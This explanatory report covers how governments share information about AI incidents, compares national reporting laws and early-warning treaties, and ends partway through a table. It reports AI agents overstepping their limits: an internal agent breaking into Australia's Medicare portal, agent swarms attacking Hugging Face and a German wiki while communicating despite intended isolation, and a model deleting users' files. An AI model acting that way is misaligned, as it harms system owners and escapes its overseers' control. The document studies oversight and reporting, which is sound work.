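# How countries share information about AI incidents and computing power, and how reluctant jurisdictions are brought in

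## Why information about AI incidents has to cross borders

International cooperation on AI incidents means that governments warn each other about harm from AI systems, obtain evidence from companies abroad, exchange data on computing power and enforce rules together. They need to cooperate because a system that a company runs in one country can do damage in another, while the records of what it did stay with the company. In June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself) run by the American company OpenAI used its internet access to reach non-public files on an Australian government website. The Australian government learned of this in September from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox.

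### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a statistics portal where researchers get aggregate figures. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that the server behind the Medicare portal would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, dates the intrusion to between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Other accounts give 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts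 of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials. A spokesperson quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare event, and OpenAI found it only when it went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, in July. OpenAI's security team had written up the event by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That evening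 they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the event on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

The Prime Minister's office first heard of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the event. Until then, no one had news of it to share between governments, though a warning about similar agents elsewhere might have prompted an earlier search. At least 29 more days passed before OpenAI sent its email, and the last nine passed within the Australian government. The case is good evidence that notification was a month too slow and that the Australian government routed the news badly, but much weaker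 evidence that any reporting scheme would have caught the agent in June.

During those 29 days, a US body that had received a report from OpenAI could have called the Signals Directorate the same day. No such body appears in Information Age's timeline. Either no American authority knew, or one knew and did not pass it on, and a channel between governments helps only in the second case. Such a channel therefore depends on domestic reporting duties to supply it with information. Australia had no such duty. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was theirs to make. High-level contact did not make up for this either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Deputy Prime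 Minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice came.

From mid-September, Australia held information that other countries might have used. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with misaligned agents, which take actions their users did not intend. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and the company said nothing about it for weeks. A government that is notified only about incidents on its own websites may mistake part of a pattern for an isolated event. Officials in Canberra were in that position on 18 September, when a minister's staffer learned from the news that OpenAI was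 disclosing six more incidents overseas.

The same officials had their own reasons to keep quiet. Services Australia's chief information security officer wrote that day that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The briefing for the minister described the event as "low impact", with no regulatory implications. A warning system that let the affected state decide what was serious enough to share would probably have carried nothing that week.

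### The hearing of 6 October and what followed

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary inquiry on AI at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his testimony that staff chose the inbox because they thought of the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI's new rule was to notify at once, even with partial information, and Kwon cited a later case in which it alerted the government of New South Wales within 48 hours.

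The inquiry has since produced mainly recommendations rather than findings of fact. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises the committee's letter of 12 October to the Prime Minister, which asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee's final report in November made 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports. Most of what the public knows about the sequence of events comes from documents that the government tabled on 23 November at a senator's request.

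A separate "rapid review" ran inside the government. Its *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, mentions Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting" only as context and sets only domestic tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not publish its findings. One recommendation is to consider requiring safety incidents to be reported by a deadline, and ministers plan a new regulator and a bill in 2027. The federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

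Governments would still need to share information about AI incidents even if every developer had to tell every affected state directly within 48 hours, as in New South Wales. Direct reporting is probably enough for a large company that monitors its agents, wants to keep its Australian customers and knows whose server it has entered, and a relay through a foreign government would only add delay. But an Australian regulator has little hold over a developer with no business in Australia, and a developer that doesn't monitor its agents may not know it has anything to report. Direct reporting also leaves Canberra with the company's version of events and no independent check. The committee had the same problem with independent checks. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), its final report calls for evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and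 suggests going through the network of AI safety institutes when developers train their models offshore, which amounts to relying on other governments.

### Incidents, near misses and the bodies that hear of them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. The agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss. Marles at first described the contact with the institute's website as "entirely normal", which suggests how easily official accounts can omit near misses. The intrusion into the Medicare portal was a small incident, because the agent read files it had no permission to read and the agency shut down a public service in response. It would also be a near miss under a definition that counts only injury to people or the loss of personal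 data, and laws differ on what counts as an incident.

Harm can also occur in many countries at once, with no single victim to notify. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects developers' reports that one of OpenAI's models deleted their files and databases without permission. It describes the affected users as spread across the world.

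A country's incident authority is the public body that receives reports of AI incidents, whether or not it can also impose penalties. Australia had not set one up by June, which helps to explain why the notice went to the cyber security team of the agency whose server the agent had entered. An AI safety institute, by contrast, is a government body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to compel or punish. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily. A House of Commons committee therefore wants a separate regulator beside it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Australia's institute opened in early 2026 and had no fixed place in the reporting chain. Services Australia had not involved the institute when someone in the minister's office texted on 19 September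 to ask whether it had, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI models, counted in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips and hours. Governments are interested in it because chips and data centres are physical, which makes them easier to count than software. Even a search for evidence can now use a large amount of compute. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it was running about 7,000 graphics processors, at more than US$500,000 a day, to look for misbehaviour in some 50 petabytes of records. An outside regulator could hardly repeat that search, even if it had the records.

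Incident reporting, information sharing and incident response are easy to confuse, and the Australian government more or less confused them in September. In reporting, a company tells a state about an incident. In sharing, states or firms exchange information with each other, while response means stopping the damage and repairing it. OpenAI's email was the closest thing to a report that the government received, and it went to people whose job was response. They sensibly confirmed the flaw, then closed it and searched the logs for further traces, but they told the rest of the government late. When the minister's office asked about the safety institute, the security chief answered that the first effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt".

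### Four forms of cooperation

In early notification, one government warns another soon after an incident, without being asked. In exchange on request, a regulator gives a foreign regulator the specific information it requested. In automatic exchange, governments send each other agreed categories of data on a fixed schedule. In joint enforcement, authorities in two or more countries investigate a company together or help carry out each other's measures against it.

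These forms of cooperation cannot replace one another. In August, Australia could not have used exchange on request because it did not know there was anything to ask about; only a warning could have helped. After 10 September, it needed to request information. Services Australia was checking its logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI's notice described, but OpenAI held the record of the agent's run. The Signals Directorate asked OpenAI for more information and, on 17 September, helped arrange a call for 22 September with the company's security team in San Francisco. OpenAI was willing, but if it had refused, Australia would have needed an American authority with the power to demand the record and a reason to hand it over. Automatic exchange suits countable things that change slowly, such as large stocks of chips, and would have been of little use against an intrusion that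 took about an hour. Joint enforcement did not come up because Australia had opened no criminal case for others to join.

### Three kinds of uncooperative jurisdiction

All four forms fail if the country where the evidence is located does not take part. An uncooperative jurisdiction is a country or territory that does not share information, and the remedy depends on why it does not share.

Some states lack the means to share information about AI incidents. They may have no incident authority, no staff who can read a technical report, no secure line to foreign counterparts, or no law that lets officials send information abroad. Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, yet it took almost 36 hours to open an email and nine days to get the news to the Prime Minister. A poorer state might not answer at all. Money, training and borrowed expertise address the cause, while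 penalties do not and may drive the state out of the arrangement.

Others gain by staying out. A territory can attract developers or data centres by asking them few questions and sharing nothing with foreign governments. The Australian committee wants companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in the country. Developers who dislike such a condition will find places without it a little more attractive. Even governments that favour strict rules have a reason to keep developers happy. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Australia's government is keen for American AI companies to invest there. Training courses do not help when a territory chooses not to share information. Members have to make that choice less attractive, by withholding some benefit from outsiders or by penalising them for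 staying out.

A third group of states objects to the arrangement itself. Such a state may be able to share information and gain little by withholding it, yet see the scheme as a rival's tool or as foreign interference. Allies already have milder disputes over who may regulate technology companies. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington criticised Australia for banning social media for children under 16. Assistance does not address a state's objection to the scheme, and pressure can confirm its suspicions. The remaining options are a narrower deal on dangers that both sides fear, perhaps outside the main agreement, and defences that members can set up without the other state's consent.

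The three cases can look the same from outside, because a foreign regulator sees only an unanswered letter. A government that benefits from silence also has good reason to claim that it lacks staff. Offering help can partly distinguish the cases, because a state that lacks the means will usually accept and start sending some information, while one that gains by staying out may take the money and still send nothing.

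## What national reporting laws collect

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of advanced AI to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal that June, the intrusion probably did not qualify, because most of the law's triggers require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the agent caused none of these. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under the law to report it, and California would have had no report to share with the Australian government.

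### The main duties side by side

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. California and New York have since passed reporting laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme in South Korea for banks and other financial firms.

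| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred |
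| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the code adds serious security breaches, such as theft of a model | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority |
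| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services | Illegal content | Promptly | The competent authorities |
| South Korea, financial-sector AI guidelines of 2026 | Financial companies, voluntarily | An AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur | Immediately | Financial supervisor |

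The laws differ more in what triggers a report than in their deadlines. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either because someone gained access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This fourth kind requires no injury and is the closest the law comes to requiring reports of near misses.

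The Chinese measures concern what a model generates, so they would not cover an agent that breaks into a server. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, would cover the break-in. They give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a major incident and most others four. India has a similar rule with a six-hour limit. But these rules mostly put the duty to report on whoever runs the damaged system, and that operator may not notice the intrusion, as Services Australia did not.

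Most of these laws also restrict what officials may do with a report. California's statute exempts incident reports from the state's public records act and lets the state share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. It does not mention foreign governments. The EU Act requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets, and it allows confidential information to go to foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement. The Chinese measures require officials to protect state secrets, business secrets and personal data.

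### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before most of its rules on high-risk systems had begun to apply. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the definition of a high-risk system and the duties that come with it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

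Article 73 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, so Schwab and colleagues count it as binding and in force. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply yet, so Article 73 probably applies to nobody before December 2027. Even then, the Act will not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

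The Omnibus also changes who receives incident reports. A company that built both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it will usually report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of to a national authority. The AI Office must then promptly inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is located. For example, if an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system injures someone in Poland, the original rule would have sent the report to the Polish authority. Under the new rule, the company reports to the AI Office, which informs Ireland. The paragraph that sets this route does not require anyone to inform Poland.

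For now, Europe's reports should come mainly under Article 55, which covers the largest general-purpose models and which the Omnibus left in place. The Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the specific deadlines are in the code of practice and bind only the companies that signed it.

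### The federal gap in the United States

No federal law requires American AI developers in general to report incidents, but some sectors have their own rules. Carmakers must report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries. Neither rule covers a general-purpose agent running on someone else's server.

Bills in Congress have mostly proposed voluntary schemes. Wei and Heim list two bills from 2024, one by Senators Warner and Tillis and one by Representative Ross, that would have set up or explored voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both lapsed when that Congress ended. White House memoranda issued in 2024 required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies, but the next administration replaced them in 2025.

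On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor may well learn of an incident, but the accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to tell the government and no penalty for failing to. Five days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Companies may eventually be able to send the Force voluntary reports, but Clayton's appointment does not oblige them to report anything. A reporting requirement would take a statute or a power that Congress has already given an agency.

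A foreign government that wants official information about an American AI incident therefore depends mainly on California's emergency-management office and, from January 2027, on New York's financial regulator.

### Twenty middle powers

Most countries host no leading AI developer and have to govern models that foreign companies build. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, and called them AI middle powers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each document addressed general-purpose AI, then coded its provisions individually. They recorded a rule as absent only after a completed search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. They identified 101 documents and 382 provisions across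 four areas, including the reporting of serious incidents.

They found 27 operative provisions in that area, but six of these are plans or powers to build reporting systems that do not yet operate. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had none at all, while France and Germany had only the EU's. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample currently has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

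Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence, and only three state both a time limit and a consequence. Two of those three are European, and the other covers generative AI in Brazil's courts.

Only six provisions set a time limit in hours or days. Two are Indian guidelines with a six-hour limit, one is the Brazilian court rule with a 72-hour limit, and three are the EU's graduated schedules. The rest use words such as "promptly", leave the limit to later rules or set none. The six limits cannot be ranked by strictness because they cover different events. India's six hours apply to cyber incidents, under a regime that predates the AI guidance. The EU's 15 days apply to serious harm caused by an AI system, which can take much longer to establish.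 A country with the shortest deadline in the sample could still receive no report of a death that didn't involve a cyberattack.

Schwab and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated time limit. That seems too strong, because regulators and courts do decide whether a delay was "undue", and the EU can fine companies that breach Article 55. But those decisions come after the delay, so they do little to help a neighbouring country that needed the news in the first week.

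The mapping is a draft, and it covers what the rules require, not whether anyone files reports. It leaves out national security rules and any duty that covers only near misses. The team also picked the sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about the rest of the world. However, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report whose leaders come from Beijing and Cambridge, had similar results. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

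Every duty in the mapping requires one organisation to report on what it controls. No public body is responsible for combining reports about several models or from several companies. According to Schwab and colleagues, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in California's law and the EU Act, neither of which has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The many small incidents that OpenAI's agents caused in 2026 were of this kind.

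### A common form

The OECD has tried to make reports comparable before countries build incompatible systems. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws on four existing sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, a public database of AI incidents, the OECD's portal for product recalls and its own incident monitor. Together these contained 88 criteria. The framework keeps ten that appeared in at least three sources and adds 19 that supply details the ten leave out, for a total of 29.

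Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Severity ranges from "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, to "disaster", so the form also covers near misses. The optional criteria include the industry, the number of people harmed, the system's degree of autonomy, the steps to reproduce the incident and any action the company has taken in response.

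The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are also optional, because the OECD wants anyone to be able to file a report, and a patient or a bank customer may not know which model was involved. Perset and colleagues also allow governments to make more fields mandatory. But the seven mandatory fields are too few for a minimum standard for exchange between governments, because an official could receive a report with all seven filled in and still not know where the event happened or whose system caused it. None of the 29 criteria covers who may see the report or whether the recipient may pass it on.

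### One event on two forms

Suppose an agent run by a Californian developer goes beyond its task and shuts down a Lyon hospital's patient records, causing a patient's death. The developer must report to California because it lost control of a frontier model and someone died. It has also signed the EU code of practice, so it must report to the AI Office within ten days. SB 53 requires California's form to cover four things, and the code has a longer list.

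| Fact about the event | California SB 53 | EU code of practice | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Required | Required, start and end | Optional |
| What happened | Short, plain statement | Chain of events | Mandatory |
| Why the event is reportable | Required | No separate field | Severity and harm type mandatory |
| Whether the company was using the model internally | Required | No separate field | No separate field |
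| Which model | No separate field | Required | Optional |
| Country | No separate field | No separate field | Optional |
| Harm and victims | No separate field | Required | Harm type mandatory, victims optional |
| The company's response | No separate field | Required | Optional |
| Root cause | No separate field | Required | No separate field |
| Related near misses | No separate field | Required if the company has found a pattern | No separate field |

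Only the date and the account of what happened are comparable across the two forms. If California sent its report to Brussels, the AI Office might not learn which model was involved, what caused the failure or what the company had done since, unless the developer had included this in its short statement. If the AI Office sent a report to California, California would not learn whether the incident involved internal use, which matters because the agent in the Medicare case was internal.

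Neither form has a separate field for the country, which a government needs to know before it can warn another. Adding one would be easy. The rules on which incidents must be reported are a harder problem, because a shared form does not help with events that nobody has to report. If the hospital had restored its records within an hour and the patient had lived, California would probably have required no report. The EU might not have required one either, since its rule on infrastructure requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible.

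### Penalty-free reporting

Governments disagree about whether companies should risk penalties for what they report. Under its AI guidelines, India plans a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that deliberately left out penalties. In the EU, by contrast, breaches of the Act can lead to fines, and the Omnibus lets the AI Office inspect premises, demand documents and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company resists.

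The case for leaving penalties out is that people hide mistakes when they could be punished for admitting them. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation staff. One study they cite estimated that the agency's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. This is encouraging but weak evidence that voluntary reporting would work for AI. A bird strike is seldom the pilot's fault and tends to leave damage that a mechanic will find anyway, whereas an AI developer may be the only party that knows an incident happened.

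Supporters of sanctions argue that a company that controls all the evidence and faces no penalty will report when it suits the company. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia fits this argument. Defenders of penalty-free reporting reasonably answer that a fine for silence works only if someone discovers the silence, and in the Medicare case perhaps nobody would have. On this view, the threat of a fine mostly punishes companies that report late and misses those that never report. Supporters of sanctions can reply that inspectors, outside auditors and whistleblowers make discovery more likely, and that without a duty to report they would have no violation to find.

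Much of the dispute goes away once the law separates the penalty for failing to report from the penalty for what a report reveals. A government can keep the first and limit the second, for example by promising not to use a prompt and honest report as evidence for a fine. In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small amount for OpenAI, which said it was spending more than that every two days to search its own records. Combining a higher penalty for silence with some protection for prompt reports looks better than either one alone, though no country has yet tried it on AI for long enough to show results. The protection should not cover reckless conduct, because a company could then avoid punishment for it simply by reporting it.

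A promise not to penalize developers for reporting is harder to keep when countries share the reports. If India tells a developer that a report carries no penalty and then sends it to the AI Office, the developer could face a European investigation because of that report. India would first have to obtain a permitted-use rule, which limits what the receiving authority may do with the information. The Omnibus has a similar rule for information the AI Office collects in its own investigations, which the office may use only for the purpose of the AI Act. That purpose includes enforcing the Act, so such a rule would not protect the developer from a fine.

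## How one country warns another

A report to a national authority helps people abroad only if the authority passes it on. Treaties require most governments to do so for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. No treaty requires it for AI incidents, though nine governments endorsed the general idea of early warning in Paris in November 2026.

### The steps of a warning

Early notification begins when a developer, victim or outside researcher detects an incident. An official then assesses it against a threshold, because if a government forwarded every report, other governments would soon stop reading them. If the incident meets the threshold, a national contact point sends a message to its foreign counterparts, directly or through an international organisation. The counterparts acknowledge the message and check their own systems. As facts come in, the sender corrects the first message, answers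 questions and tells the counterparts when the danger has passed.

A contact point is easy to set up, and without one a warning can stall for trivial reasons, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did. The threshold for issuing a warning is harder to get right, and the two main treaties on early warning set it in quite different ways.

### The nuclear convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden detected radioactive contamination. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it, and Soviet media announced the accident that evening. In September, states meeting in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later.

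The convention applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. It applies even if nobody has been hurt. The state whose facilities, or whose companies' facilities, were involved must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states that may be affected, giving the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location.

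The state must promptly follow up with details of the facility involved, the assumed cause, the character of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures taken or planned. It updates this information at intervals until the emergency ends, and must answer questions from affected states as far as is reasonably practicable. Every member names a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA passes notifications on to other states. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

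A first message about an AI incident could follow much the same outline. It would give the time and place, the developer and model if known, what the system did, whether it is still running and what the developer has done to stop it. Instead of the weather forecast, it would describe the traces that other countries should look for in their logs to find out whether they are victims too.

The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and it gives the IAEA no power to investigate a state that stays silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, but no government reported an accident that could explain it. Masson and colleagues compiled the measurements in a 2019 paper and concluded that the release probably came from the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility. In both 1986 and 2017, other countries knew that something had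 happened because instruments can detect radiation hundreds of kilometres away. An AI agent that enters a server leaves traces mainly in the records of the victim and the developer, so a government that kept quiet about it would be much less likely to be caught.

### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations (2005), which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted after the SARS epidemic, put the duty to warn on the state where an outbreak occurs. Annex 2 of the regulations lists a few diseases that a state must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. For other events, officials ask four questions:

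1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify, so a warning can arrive three days after the national authority heard of the event and still be on time. The state must then keep sending information such as laboratory results, case numbers and deaths. If an event falls below the threshold, a government may still consult the WHO in confidence.

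The WHO may act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, without waiting for a notification, and ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state refuses the WHO's offer to help assess the risk, and the danger is large enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked the national government for more information the next day and received it on 3 January. That was later than the rules allow, but the WHO might have waited longer without the power to act on unofficial reports.

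AI has nothing like this. The OECD's incident monitor collects public reports, but the OECD cannot require a government to confirm or deny them within a day.

The two treaties also differ on who must give the warning, and the nuclear convention is the better model for AI. Under the health rule, Australia would have had to report the Medicare intrusion, which nobody there had noticed. Under the nuclear rule, the duty would have fallen on the United States, where the developer and its records are. The health regulations do usefully add that a state should tell the WHO within 24 hours if it finds evidence, for example in a sick traveller, of a health risk outside its territory. With a similar rule for AI, a victim country could warn third countries when the developer's government does not.

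### Testing triggers for AI

Neither threshold was written with software in mind. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a threshold for AI and tested it against real incidents. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other fields, including health, nuclear safety and finance. They kept eight, which an assessor applies in order.

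The first two criteria remove events that AI did not help cause and events that existing law excludes, such as some military uses. The third escalates an incident at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone has stolen a model's weights, or the developer has lost control. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of harm, cross-border spread, irreversible damage and near misses. Each incident is placed in one of three classes: "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support; or "discard".

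The team applied the sequence to ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which point, and what evidence would have supported it at different times. They then changed some facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | A state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; two influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence |
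| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well where definitions were missing. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. No single image would count as a severe incident, so the team grouped them and treated them as one event. The study reports that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the fourth of five severity levels in any category, because the scale has no good measure of distress or loss of dignity. Both incidents still came out as "escalate".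 That result seems to depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, and another team might have decided differently.

Existing laws also have gaps in their definitions. The EU AI Act treats a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident, but an engineer can hardly test for that while handling an incident. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which set measurable thresholds for computer failures, such as more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected, or more than 24 hours of disruption.

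Some harms occur continuously rather than as single events. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These cases occur constantly in many countries, so a trigger based on cross-border spread would always be active. The study proposes that authorities agree on a baseline and send a warning when the rate changes abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way, but AI developers would first have to start counting the same things as each other.

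Data gaps arise because different parties see different parts of an incident. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn whether the person used it, while the police may see the attack without knowing that a model was involved. Finding a fault shared by several companies' models requires data from all of them. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found those campaigns, so a warning system also needs a way to receive their information.

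The designers acknowledge that their test was small, covering only ten incidents that they chose themselves. All ten were publicly known, so the test cannot show how many hidden incidents the criteria would miss. One discarded case, an alleged ricin plot, points to a flaw in the order of the steps. It was dropped because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, even though AI help with such a weapon would otherwise trigger immediate escalation. Officials often don't know what role AI played early in an emergency. The study allows for different levels of confidence about causation, and a low level should probably be enough for an alert when the possible harm is this severe.

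### The Hugging Face intrusion under a two-of-four rule

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a separate investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

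An official would have to adapt the four questions in the health regulations to use them on this case. The third, about spread, could cover both attacks by the same kind of agent on targets elsewhere and tampered files reaching users abroad. The fourth would be about restrictions on the model or its developer.

| Question, adapted to AI | Answer on 20 July |
|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | Uncertain, since the extent of the damage was still under investigation |
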